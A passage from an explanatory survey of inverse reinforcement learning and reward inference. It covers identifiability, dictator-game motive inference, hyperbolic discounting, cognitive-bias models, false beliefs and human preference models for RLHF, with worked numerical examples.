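In the left column, the diner dislikes the walk and likes fruit as much as dessert. In the right column, the diner enjoys the walk and likes fruit half as much. Both explanations predict dessert on 70% of evenings, so observing more evenings can't distinguish them, and a Bayesian who starts out thinking one is twice as likely as the other will continue to think so.

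Rewards that differ between chance outcomes can also predict the same choices. Suppose the fruit is ripe on half the evenings and the diner eats it either way. Only the average reward affects the decision to walk, so 3 for ripe fruit and 1 for unripe predicts the same choices as 2 for both, or as 0 for ripe and 4 for unripe. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between possible next states while the average stays the same.

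They prove that if the person is noisily optimal and the modeller knows β, the only ambiguities left are shaping and redistribution. The causal entropy model has the same two. The table gives the consequences for different uses, assuming the modeller has the right planner and knows the policy perfectly.

| Assumed planner | Best policy in the same setting | Ranking of all policies in the same setting | Best policy after a change in the dynamics or the discount |
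|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, with every best action visible | Determined | Undetermined, except in special cases | Not guaranteed |
| Noisily optimal | Determined | Determined | Not guaranteed |
| Maximum causal entropy | Determined | Determined | Not guaranteed |

A person whose choices are noisy, meaning they sometimes pick the option they like less, reveals more about their preferences than one who always picks the best. If a diner prefers dessert but sometimes takes fruit, how often they do so shows how much less they like fruit. A diner who never erred would take dessert every evening, whether they found fruit slightly worse or revolting. The inference works only if people make worse errors less often.

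The last column weakens the main reason for wanting a reward function. If a new supplier delivers only ripe fruit, the reward of 3 for ripe fruit gives the walk a value of 2.05 and makes fruit the better choice, while the reward of 0 makes the walk a waste of effort. Both rewards fit the old evenings. Skalse and Abate show that after even a tiny change in the dynamics, two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be as far apart as their measure allows. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and tracks how much someone can lose by acting on one reward when the other is true.

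Changing the discount has the same effect. With Φ at 100 in the kitchen instead of 1, the reward still fits the diner perfectly. But an assistant that plans with a discount of 0.89 instead of 0.9 would value the walk at 2.13 and send the diner for fruit, whereas under the original reward dessert stays ahead by 0.87. Under this reward, the diner gets 89 units from the walk and loses 98 by eating the fruit. Any sensible modeller would reject it, but on the basis of general knowledge of people, since the record can't rule it out.

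These are worst-case results, and transfer can still succeed when the modeller restricts the reward well. Combining observations from several environments can also reduce the ambiguity, as shown in 2021 work by Cao and colleagues that Skalse and Abate cite. For the diner, a month of ripe fruit would help show how much ripeness matters. All of this takes the planner as given, and the ambiguity is far worse when the modeller has to infer the planner too.

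### Reading generosity from choices

In the 2026 revision of *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) conclude that "the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself". Their evidence comes from *binary dictator games*, in which a chooser picks one of two ways to allot points to themselves and another player, who has no say.

In the main experiment, 73 students played in groups of four to eight and took turns choosing and predicting someone else's choice. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, so there were 625 possible games. Each student gave about 120 responses and had eight seconds for each.

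The researchers assumed that choosers follow the noisily optimal rule, and fitted a separate noise level to each person. They then compared 526 formulas for the utility of an option. The best one, after a penalty for complexity, was

U(A) = v × (own gain)^p + w × (other's gain)^q − e × (shortfall)^r − g × (lead)^r.

The gains are the extra points each player gets from option A over option B. The shortfall is how far the chooser ends up behind the other player under A, and the lead is how far ahead. The weights v, w, e and g stand for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and the exponents p, q and r let large amounts count for more or less than in proportion to their size.

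The average weights were 0.68 for self-interest, 0.05 for altruism, 0.02 for envy and 0.26 for guilt. A third of the choosers had a negative weight on the other player's points, which Stanley and colleagues read as spite or sadism, and 11% had a negative weight on their own points. The choices barely determine the scale of the weights here either, so the researchers added a small penalty to settle on one set. The weights are therefore meaningful mainly in comparison with each other.

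Even the comparisons need care. Stanley and colleagues report that choosers, excluding those with negative weights, valued their own points about nine times as much as the other player's. This figure is an average of individual ratios, so a few people with almost no altruism can raise it a lot. In the same calculation, self-interest averaged 76% of the two weights combined, a ratio of about three to one. The results also depend on the formula. In the 2025 version of the paper, Stanley and colleagues favoured a formula with a single exponent and found negative altruism in 27% of the same number of choosers, rather than 33%.

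To test whether their method could recover the weights, the researchers simulated choosers with known weights, gave each 60 games and fitted the model to the results. The correlation between true and recovered values was 0.83 for self-interest, 0.86 for altruism, 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt, but below 0.4 for two of the exponents. So the method can recover the main weights fairly well if people choose as the model assumes. The test can't show whether real people do choose that way, because the simulated choosers were built to follow the model.

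In a separate experiment, 83 people predicted the choices of four programmed agents, whose motives ranged from utilitarian to self-sacrificing. A model in which observers update their beliefs over a fine grid of possible motives fitted these predictions better than any of more than 15,000 models that sort agents into a few types. This is evidence about how people infer motives. The researchers knew the true motives of the agents, which they had programmed, but not those of the students.

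The paper also includes a case in which the utilities are clear but the motives are not. One chooser gives their own points a weight of 1 and the other player's a weight of 0.2. Another gives their own points a weight of 1.2 and doesn't care about the other player's, but loses 0.2 for every point they are ahead and gains 0.2 for every point they are behind. The two formulas are algebraically identical, so one person's kindness and the other's discomfort at being ahead produce the same choices in every game. Stanley and colleagues avoid this problem by giving envy and guilt separate weights, which makes the formulas differ. But their solution relies on having the right formula, and another one, in which people judge payoffs as gains or losses from the midpoint of 3, fitted 37 of the 73 students better.

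The students also knew that they might meet the same player again with the roles reversed, and Stanley and colleagues accept that this probably made some of them more cooperative. In a sequential model, Q would include the hoped-for return favour as a future reward to the chooser. The fitted formula includes only rewards from the current game, so it counts a favour done in the hope of getting one back as concern for the other player.

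## Writing known biases into the model

The noisily optimal rule treats every departure from the best action as random, so it can't describe someone who keeps erring in the same direction. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. A model with only random errors can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier from one who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A modeller who knows that people tend to underestimate such work can conclude that the student wanted to finish earlier.

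To use this kind of knowledge, the modeller specifies how the bias changes the planner and leaves its strength, k, as an adjustable number. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every combination of reward and strength:

P(R, k | choices) ∝ P(choices | R, k) × P(R, k).

The pull of food within reach in the dinner example was a bias of this kind, but there the modeller assumed its size was 1.5. Here the modeller infers the bias's size and the reward together from the choices.

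### Hyperbolic discounting

With the discount γ from the previous section, each extra step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. This is *exponential discounting*, and it never makes a person change their mind just because time has passed. Evans and colleagues instead use *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward at delay d counts for

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, and a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts for only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, by 3.44 to 3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

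People's choices also depend on how they expect to choose later. A *naive* planner assumes that their future self will weigh the options as they do now, while a *sophisticated* planner correctly predicts that their future self will be impatient too.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising one step later gives −16, and the benefits a step after that are worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so it seems worthwhile. After buying the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is worth 0. The naive planner therefore buys the membership and goes home. The sophisticated planner predicts this and never buys it. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* planner,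 who has the same reward function and k as the other two but sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Even if the modeller knows that the person is naive and that k is 1, the choices don't show whether going home is a lapse. Suppose another person gains 1 from simply owning a membership, loses 1.5 by exercising and later gains 1 in benefits. At the outset, buying is again worth 1, and at the gym, exercising is again worth −1.5 + 1/2 = −1. This person's choice probabilities are therefore the same as the original person's, even with noise. But if we ignore the discounting, exercising would give the original person a net gain of 14 and this one a net loss of 0.5. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every setting that ends after a limited number of steps, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour doesn't determine what would be best for the same person under exponential discounting, except possibly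 at one particular rate. The modeller therefore has to restrict the reward in advance, for instance by assuming that nobody gains from simply owning a gym membership.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) writes temptation into a planner differently, by describing a person as a compromise between two systems, each with its own reward and discount rate. Choices about the distant future then reflect almost only the patient system. A modeller who uses this version must also decide whether the impatient system's reward is part of what the person values.

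### A walk past the donut shop

Evans and colleagues placed both kinds of planner on a small map with two branches of a donut store, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Alice, who is naive, sets out for the cafe by the shortest route but stops to eat at a donut store on the way. Neither taste alone explains her walk. If she had wanted only a donut, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store and reaches the cafe.

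Some invented numbers show how this works. Let donuts be worth 9 and the cafe 20, with k = 1.

| Option at the start | Steps away | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut store | 4 | 9/5 = 1.80 |
| Donut store on the short route | 5 | 9/6 = 1.50 |
| Cafe by the short route | 8 | 20/9 = 2.22 |
| Cafe by the detour | 9 | 20/10 = 2.00 |

Alice heads for the cafe by the short route. Four steps later, the donuts are one step away and worth 9/2 = 4.5, while the cafe is four steps away and worth 20/5 = 4, so she gives in and gets donuts. Beth knows that she would do the same on the short route. At the start, the donuts are worth only 1.5 to her, so she takes the detour. If there were no detour, she would go straight to the nearer donut store.

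An observer can use Alice's walk to estimate how much she values the cafe. Given that donuts are worth 9 and k is 1, the cafe must be worth more than 16.2, or she would have gone to the nearer donut store, and less than 22.5, or she would have walked on. Evans and colleagues' model isn't given these numbers, but it leads to the same kind of conclusion, that Alice either chooses very noisily or is naive and prefers the cafe, though not by too much.

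The model computes the probability, given the walk, of each of many combinations of utilities, k, noise level, type of planner and beliefs about which places are open. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is especially tempting up close.

Beth's beliefs can also explain the same walk. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and she may not know it. She might have walked to the noodle shop, found the door locked, and gone to the cafe instead. The walk is evidence that she likes noodles if she was confident the shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if she thought it was closed.

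In one example, a person eats donuts in two episodes out of three and reaches the cafe once, by Beth's detour. The noisily optimal rule would favour donuts because the person chose them more often, but Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the person prefers the cafe. The detour is evidence for the cafe, because someone who liked donuts best would have no reason to avoid them. Someone who preferred the cafe but was easily tempted might act as this person did in all three episodes. A model without time inconsistency has to treat the detour as noise, which also makes its predictions of future choices vaguer.

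A probability of 0.59 is only about 1.4 to 1 in favour of the cafe. It also depends on how likely the modeller thought very noisy choices were to begin with, and would be higher if the modeller had thought them less likely.

### What human judges can confirm

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two episodes suggesting that she preferred the cafe. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and the highest-rated were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it.

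In the second experiment, people got no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for a version of Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. They now mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model's ranking was similar, with the same three leading explanations for each walk. Temptation ranks lower here because it explains the walk only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, like the one from 16.2 to 22.5 above.

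In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and 54% inferred a preference for the cafe, close to the model's 0.59. Evans and colleagues give a 95% margin of 7 points, but for 50 yes-or-no answers 7 points is one standard error, and the 95% margin would be about 14. The result is compatible with an even split, though it shows that many people don't simply go by the more frequent choice.

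These experiments can confirm that the model interprets behaviour much as ordinary people do, but not that either is right, because Alice and Beth are fictional and have no preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues accept this limit and say that finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority for further work.

### One equation, many biases

Hyperbolic discounting is one of many known biases. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) groups a range of them by which of five parts of the Bellman equation each one alters.

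| Part of the equation | Bias | How to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisation | Noisy choice | Replace the best action's value with an average weighted towards better actions |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | Raise each probability to the power n and rescale |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescale |
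| Reward | Prospect bias, including loss aversion | Replace a gain by ln(1 + gain) and a loss by −c × ln(1 + loss) |
| Summation | Neglect of duration | Count the best single moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Short-sighted discounting | Lower γ |
| Discounting | Short horizon | Ignore everything more than h steps ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discount steeply at first and gently later |

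For example, with n = 2, a person believes an action with an 80% chance of success will work 94% of the time. With ω = 1, an even chance of winning 1 unit or nothing feels like a 73% chance of winning.

Chan and colleagues tested these biases on simulated people because researchers can't assign a bias to a real person or look up the person's true reward to check their inference. The team generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Each of three states gave a reward that could take four values, which makes 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated person acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and an observer who knew the exact bias and its strength updated the probability of each candidate.

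The score was the negative log of the probability that the observer finally assigned to the true reward, so lower is better. An observer who learned nothing would score ln 64 = 4.16.

### What a short-sighted driver reveals

The diner's occasional fruit showed that noisy choices can reveal more than flawless ones, and the same is true of choices shaped by other biases. Given enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than from a rational person. With 30 steps, optimism was the most informative, followed by the illusion of control and noisy choice. The best setting for the illusion of control, n = 0.1, describes the opposite error, in which people think they have almost no influence on what happens. Chan and colleagues compared each bias at its best strength, so their result shows only that a bias can help. Many other settings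 made inference worse, especially the extreme ones.

The reason is easiest to see in their driving simulation. A driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane while keeping up speed, but two slower cars are already in that lane. The observer has to work out how much the driver cares about speed, out of four possible levels. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars at every level, so the manoeuvre reveals nothing about how much they care. Drivers who plan only three or five steps ahead also merge there if they care little about speed, but swerve off the road to overtake the car in front if they care a lot.

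| Planning horizon | Observer's score | Average probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 25% |

With four candidates, an observer who learned nothing would score ln 4 = 1.386, almost exactly the score for the seven-step driver. The other scores also make sense. If behaviour sorts the four candidates into two pairs, the expected score is 0.693, and if it separates one from the other three, it is 0.824. (The percentages are geometric means.)

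A second method, which estimates a single set of reward weights, also did better with the short-sighted drivers. The similarity between the estimated and true weights, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.999 for the three-step driver and 0.350 for the seven-step driver. But Chan and colleagues started the search from the true weights, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

The results were similar in a small gridworld, where a simulated person walks across ice towards one of two rewards and tries not to fall into a hole. A rational walker always detours around the hole to the larger reward. A walker who plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth anything, so this walker's choice reveals whether the smaller reward has any value.

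A bias is informative when it makes people with different goals behave differently. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That would help only if the robot's model of those people included the short-sightedness.

### Worse than not inferring at all

Chan and colleagues then gave the observer the wrong planner. The simulated people had the same biases as before, but the observer assumed they were noisily optimal, with β = 10. It often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept the original probabilities. The harm from the wrong planner was also much larger than the differences between correctly modelled biases.

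In the gridworld, for example, a walker who plans four steps ahead or fewer sees only the nearby reward and goes to it. The noisily optimal model treats the walker as having considered the distant reward too, which implies that the nearby one can't be much smaller. More walks of the same kind raise the probability that the model assigns to this wrong conclusion.

Such confidence worsens the score, as it did for the forecasting models. With four candidates, an observer who gives the true one a probability of 3% scores 3.5, which is worse than the 1.39 for inferring nothing.

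The model of the bias doesn't have to be perfect. In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed noisy optimality. An observer who confused two forms of short-sightedness, a short horizon and a low γ, also did better than one who ignored short-sightedness. These results come from particular simulations and don't limit how large the error can be in other cases.

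### The modeller has to know the kind of bias

To build even an approximate model, the modeller must know roughly what kind of bias is present. *What are biases anyway*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that "bias" can refer to very different kinds of mathematical object, and that none of its toy examples seemed very general. In Chan and colleagues' table alone, the word can mean a false probability, a distorted reward or a short horizon.

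*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* shows how much this method depends on recognising the bias. Its simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model judged which preferences were probably biased and should get a lower β. A second model trained with these values of β gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.7% after training with a fixed β. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the method beat a fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For four kinds that the judge detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point.

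Real people's choices can also fit a biased planner better than a noisy one. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 50 people online which of two towers of cups they would build with a robot. The stable tower earned 20 points for certain. The unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most people chose the stable tower, but the noisily optimal rule can't predict a majority for the option with the lower average.

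Kwon and colleagues used *prospect theory*, a model from behavioural economics that distorts both rewards and probabilities. For instance, raising each payoff to the power 0.8 makes large amounts count for less than their face value, and the stable tower then scores higher, 11.0 to 8.3. The fitted model matched people's choices far better than the noisily optimal one. It also did better with 30 people who imagined driving towards a yellow light, but only when the light rarely turned red and most of them stopped anyway. When the light usually turned red, stopping was the best choice, and the two models did equally well.

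In a laboratory test with ten people, a robot arm that used prospect theory got in their way less and finished the tower sooner, which is good evidence that the model is useful for coordination. The evidence from the fit is weaker, because Kwon and colleagues compared the two models on the same choices they had fitted them to, and prospect theory has more adjustable numbers. The researchers also told people how many points each tower was worth, so they didn't have to infer a reward from people's choices. Someone who gives up one point on average to be sure of 20 may simply dislike risk, which isn't obviously a mistake.

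A more realistic planner isn't always better for deciding how to act, either. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) simulated an AI system that decides when to encourage people towards a distant goal, as an app might do for daily physical therapy. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically, and the system was given their k. But when it also had to learn how their actions changed their situation, it did better if it treated them as exponential discounters with a carefully chosen γ. The hyperbolic version estimated the value of their actions more accurately, but missed more occasions when they needed encouragement. Moore and colleagues specified the goal in advance, so the system didn't have to infer what people wanted.

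Most of these studies therefore give the observer either the bias or the reward and ask it to infer the other. Except in the tests with a wrong planner, Chan and colleagues told the observer the bias and asked it to infer the reward. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) did the reverse in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They started with a known reward and inferred how much simulated drivers overlook certain objects.

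In one example from Banerjee and colleagues, a driver tends to overlook ice and so plans a route as if some of it weren't there. They checked whether ordinary IRL could explain the driving as a liking for ice. They gave it the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount. The best-fitting model still drove too erratically and sometimes failed to reach the destination. It also drove mainly over one of two patches that the original driver had used about equally.

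Banerjee and colleagues then used ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. They specified three biases to look for in advance, and recovered the attention biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. They have not yet tried the method on human drivers, whose biases and rewards are not known beforehand.

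## Allowing for false beliefs and for learning

People act on what they believe, so a false belief can look like a preference. In the example of the closed noodle shop, the modeller had a short list of possible beliefs to consider, but often nobody knows in advance which of a person's beliefs are false.

The invented diner can have such a belief too. In an earlier version, dessert and fruit were worth 2 units each, and the diner took the dessert on 70% of evenings because fruit meant a walk to the kitchen. Suppose instead that fruit is worth 3, but the diner thinks there is only a two-thirds chance of finding any. The walk then has a Q of −0.65 + 0.9 × (2/3) × 3 = 1.15, as before, and the diner again takes the dessert on 70% of evenings, so the record from the table fits both diners equally well. If the fruit bowl is actually always full, the walk is worth 2.05 to the second diner, and fruit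 is a better choice than the dessert, which is worth 2.

### Inferring beliefs from tasks with a known goal

A modeller can separate beliefs from tastes by first watching people in tasks where the reward is known. Suppose the diner earns 3 units for each piece of fruit brought to a guest, and nothing for staying seated. With β = 1, a diner who is sure of finding fruit should get up 89% of the time, and one who thinks the chance is two-thirds should get up 76% of the time. The modeller can infer the diner's belief from how often they get up, then use it to interpret the evenings when the diner chooses for themselves.

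Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a general method for estimating a person's believed *dynamics*, the probabilities the person assigns to each next state after each action. They assume that the person follows the maximum causal entropy model under the believed dynamics instead of the real ones. Each practice task has its own known reward and its own Q, but the believed dynamics are the same in all of them. The method adjusts the dynamics and the Qs together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, with a penalty whenever a Q violates the Bellman equation under the believed dynamics.

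The method needs several tasks. With only one, it can infer the useless belief that every action leads to the best possible place for that task. Fitting the same belief to journeys towards many different targets rules this out.

Reddy and colleagues simulated a person walking on a grid of 49 squares with scrambled direction buttons. Their estimates of the walker's beliefs about the buttons became more accurate as the number of practice targets grew. Ordinary IRL inferred the wrong rewards when it assumed that the walker knew what the buttons did, but accurate ones when it used the estimated beliefs. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time beat random guessing but did much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

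They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between people. They used the method to search 100 random versions of the game's physics for those that best explained the unassisted play, and found that people flew as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

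The assistance software used this result to work out where each key press would have sent the lander in the slower game, then fired whichever thruster would bring the real lander closest to that position. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

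This is good evidence that the inferred belief is useful, but weaker evidence that the players held it, because their true beliefs were unknown. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly might fly in the same way, and would also benefit from the assistance, which cut the lander's average speed by 30%. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. Whether the players held the inferred belief hardly matters to someone building the assistant, but it matters to an instructor who wants to know whether explaining the physics would help.

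### Fixing the standard of good choice

Ordinary IRL fixes the person's beliefs and fits the reward, while the Lunar Lander study did the reverse. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) treats both as cases of one procedure, in which the analyst splits the planner's parameters into two groups. The *normative* parameters describe good choice, and the analyst fixes them in advance. The *descriptive* parameters describe how the person departs from good choice, and the analyst fits them to the recorded behaviour. The analyst has to fix some parameters because behaviour alone can't determine both the reward and the planner.

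The result is the closest match to the person's behaviour that the chosen planner can produce. Jarrett and colleagues call it an "as-if" interpretation and don't claim that the fitted parameters describe how anyone actually thinks.

In the main example, the descriptive parameters are limits on processing information. The person starts with a default way of acting, a neutral view of how the world works, and a default expectation about where their beliefs will end up. Departing from any of these carries a penalty, which grows with the distance between the new probabilities and the default ones. The person maximises reward minus the three penalties, each multiplied by its own weight.

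- A low price on departing from default actions makes the person *flexible*. If the default is to choose evenly among the actions, this is the noisily optimal rule, with β equal to 1 divided by the price.
- The price on departing from the neutral view sets the person's *optimism*. The person multiplies the probability of each possible version of the world by exp(value / price), where the value is what they could expect if that version were true. Chan and colleagues' optimism bias has the same form.
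- The third price sets how *adaptive* the person is, meaning how readily they accept surprising changes in their own beliefs.

Jarrett and colleagues tried this on a simulated doctor who must decide whether a patient has a disease that half of all patients have. Each test is right 70% of the time and subtracts 1 from the doctor's score. A correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 36. Two positive tests raise the probability of disease to 84%, and a third raises it to 93%. If the doctor knows how accurate the tests are and discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, a diagnosis after two positives is worth 2.9 on average, while further testing is worth 3.2. The doctor should therefore wait for a third positive, though the advantage is small.

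Two different biases lead doctors to stop after two tests. An optimistic doctor thinks the tests are more informative than they are. A doctor who is not adaptive evaluates the evidence correctly but requires less of it. The fitted parameters distinguished the two biases. Ordinary IRL could not, because it could adjust only the reward. For the optimistic doctor, it inferred that a wrong diagnosis was 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good, and for the other doctor it inferred 2.6 times. The true figure was 3.6 for both.

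But the fitted parameters could do this only because the analyst had fixed the reward at its correct value. An unbiased doctor who really considered a wrong diagnosis only 2.7 times as bad would also stop after two positives. With the ratio fixed at 3.6, the method would count this doctor's different values as a bias. What counts as a bias therefore depends on the ratio, which is a normative assumption.

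This matters more for real records, where nobody knows the true ratio. Jarrett and colleagues fitted the model to data collected every six months on 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, in which clinicians decided whether to order a brain scan. They set the cost of a scan at 1 and the reward for becoming more than 90% certain of the patient's condition at 2.5. The table gives the fitted penalty for departing from the neutral view, where a higher penalty means less optimism.

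| Patients | Fitted price | Extra weight on a possibility that is better by 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.86 | 30% |
| With the ApoE4 genetic risk factor | 601.74 | 0.2% |
| Female | 920.70 | 0.1% |
| Over 75 | 2,265.30 | 0.04% |

The numbers in the last three rows look very different, but all three mean that the clinicians showed practically no optimism. The only substantial contrast is between these groups and patients overall. Jarrett and colleagues note that this contrast agrees with medical knowledge, since clinicians have reason to be warier with patients at higher risk. But it depends on the chosen rewards, and in a research study the protocol, as well as the clinician's judgement, may influence who gets a scan.

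### What a comparison between two clips reveals

Developers often learn a reward by showing people two short clips of a robot or a game character and asking which is better, rather than by watching people act. This requires a model of how people judge a clip that stops before the outcome is known. The usual model gives each clip a score and applies the exponential rule, so that the log-odds of choosing one clip over the other equal the difference between their scores. There are three main candidates for the score.

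| Account | Score of a clip | What the person is assumed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r | The reward within the clip |
| Regret | −Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a)) | How far each action falls short of the best one |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r + V(last state) | The reward within the clip plus what they expect to follow |

Here r is the reward at each step, and V*(s) is the total reward from acting optimally from state s onwards. V without the star is the person's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong.

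A simplified version of an example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how the three accounts differ. A robot stands on the second square of a seven-square corridor. Reaching the treasure on the seventh square earns 10, and each step costs 1. In clip A the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes one step right. The left end is a dead end, but the person watching thinks the corridor wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot out on the right, where the treasure is. This person therefore picks A.

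| Account | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted chance of choosing A | What a modeller would infer from many such answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −1 | 50% | Stepping left is rewarding in itself |
| Regret, with the true map | −2 | 0 | 12% | There is something valuable on the left |
| Bootstrapped return, with the person's map | −1 + 9 = 8 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 88% | The person expects to do well from the left end |

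The first two inferences could lead the robot into a dead end. Under the third, the treasure is still the goal, so a robot with the true map can go right.

Still, the evidence that people look beyond the clip is fairly good. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people to steer a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each step had a small cost that depended on the road. Removing people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average NLL was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin. This means regret gave people's actual answers an average probability of 57%, and partial return 54%.

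With few comparisons, the rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial return model. With many comparisons, both models did well, but only after Knox and colleagues had collected a second set of comparisons specifically to help the partial return model. Without that second set, the partial return model led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

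One reason is that if two clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every step raises both partial returns equally and leaves the predicted answers unchanged. This matters in tasks that can end. In the corridor, a reward of +1 per step would fit comparisons as well as a reward of −1, but with +1 the robot would do best to wander forever. Regret does change when the reward is shifted this way, because the best action changes.

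Partial return also doesn't account for how likely each outcome was. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10, and the alternative is a certain 0. Someone who always prefers the clip with the better outcome ranks winning first, the certain 0 second and losing last. They give the same ranking whether the prize is 9 or 11, although the gamble is worth taking only if it is 11. Someone who judges by regret would, when the prize is 11, prefer a clip of the gamble to the safe clip even if the gambler loses. Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons made by regret determine which policies are best, given an unlimited number of them covering every pair of clips. They suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are trained and asked.

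The van study provides little evidence about which of the two forward-looking accounts is right. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes another score, the change in expected return, which counts the reward in the clip and the change in value from its first state to its last. When each action has only one possible outcome, as in the van study, this score equals the regret score. Regret and bootstrapped return differ when people have false beliefs, but the participants had learned the rules and practised on the map, so their expectations were probably fairly accurate.

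If people judge by regret but the modeller assumes they judge by partial return, the modeller learns how good each action is and mistakes that for the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes this error. Marklund and Van Roy show that this substitute still ranks policies correctly if the person's beliefs about the environment are right. When those beliefs are wrong, none of the three models is guaranteed to recover the person's goal from answers based on regret.

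Their main theorem is more encouraging for answers based on bootstrapped return. It assumes that a reward function can represent what the person wants over an unlimited future, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The person can be quite wrong about that future, as long as they think the clip has no permanent effect on where things end up. Under these assumptions, if a reward and V together fit all the person's preferences between clips, that reward ranks the unlimited futures correctly.

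A single answer can't separate the two parts, since the person in the corridor might just like stepping left. Comparing clips that end in the same state helps, because V is then the same for both clips and cancels out. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people with the same goal on a five-by-five grid, one of whom thought the robot could walk through walls. They recovered the same reward from both people, but needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to get within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when all the clips ended in the same state. They have not tested the method on real people, whose beliefs might also change as they watch the clips.

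### When people miss the difference

All three accounts assume that people notice what distinguishes the options. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, drops this assumption and writes the log-odds of an answer as

η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see on full reflection, β is the attention that this particular question gets, and η is a default, such as a liking for the first or the longer answer. A person might choose one chatbot answer over another 55% of the time because it is slightly better (Δ = 0.2 with β = 1), or because it is much better in a way that is hard to notice (Δ = 4 with β = 0.05). The second case might be a fluent answer with a subtle but serious error. The usual model, which has one β for every question, treats both as near-ties.

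Uneven attention can put the wrong option first even when most people answer every question correctly. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and people compare each pair 100 times.

| Comparison | Votes for the better option | Votes for the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 88 | 12 |

With equal numbers of comparisons, the standard model ranks options by their total wins. B has 128 wins and A has 120, so B comes first, although A won both of its contests. B has more wins because C's flaw was easier to spot next to B than next to A.

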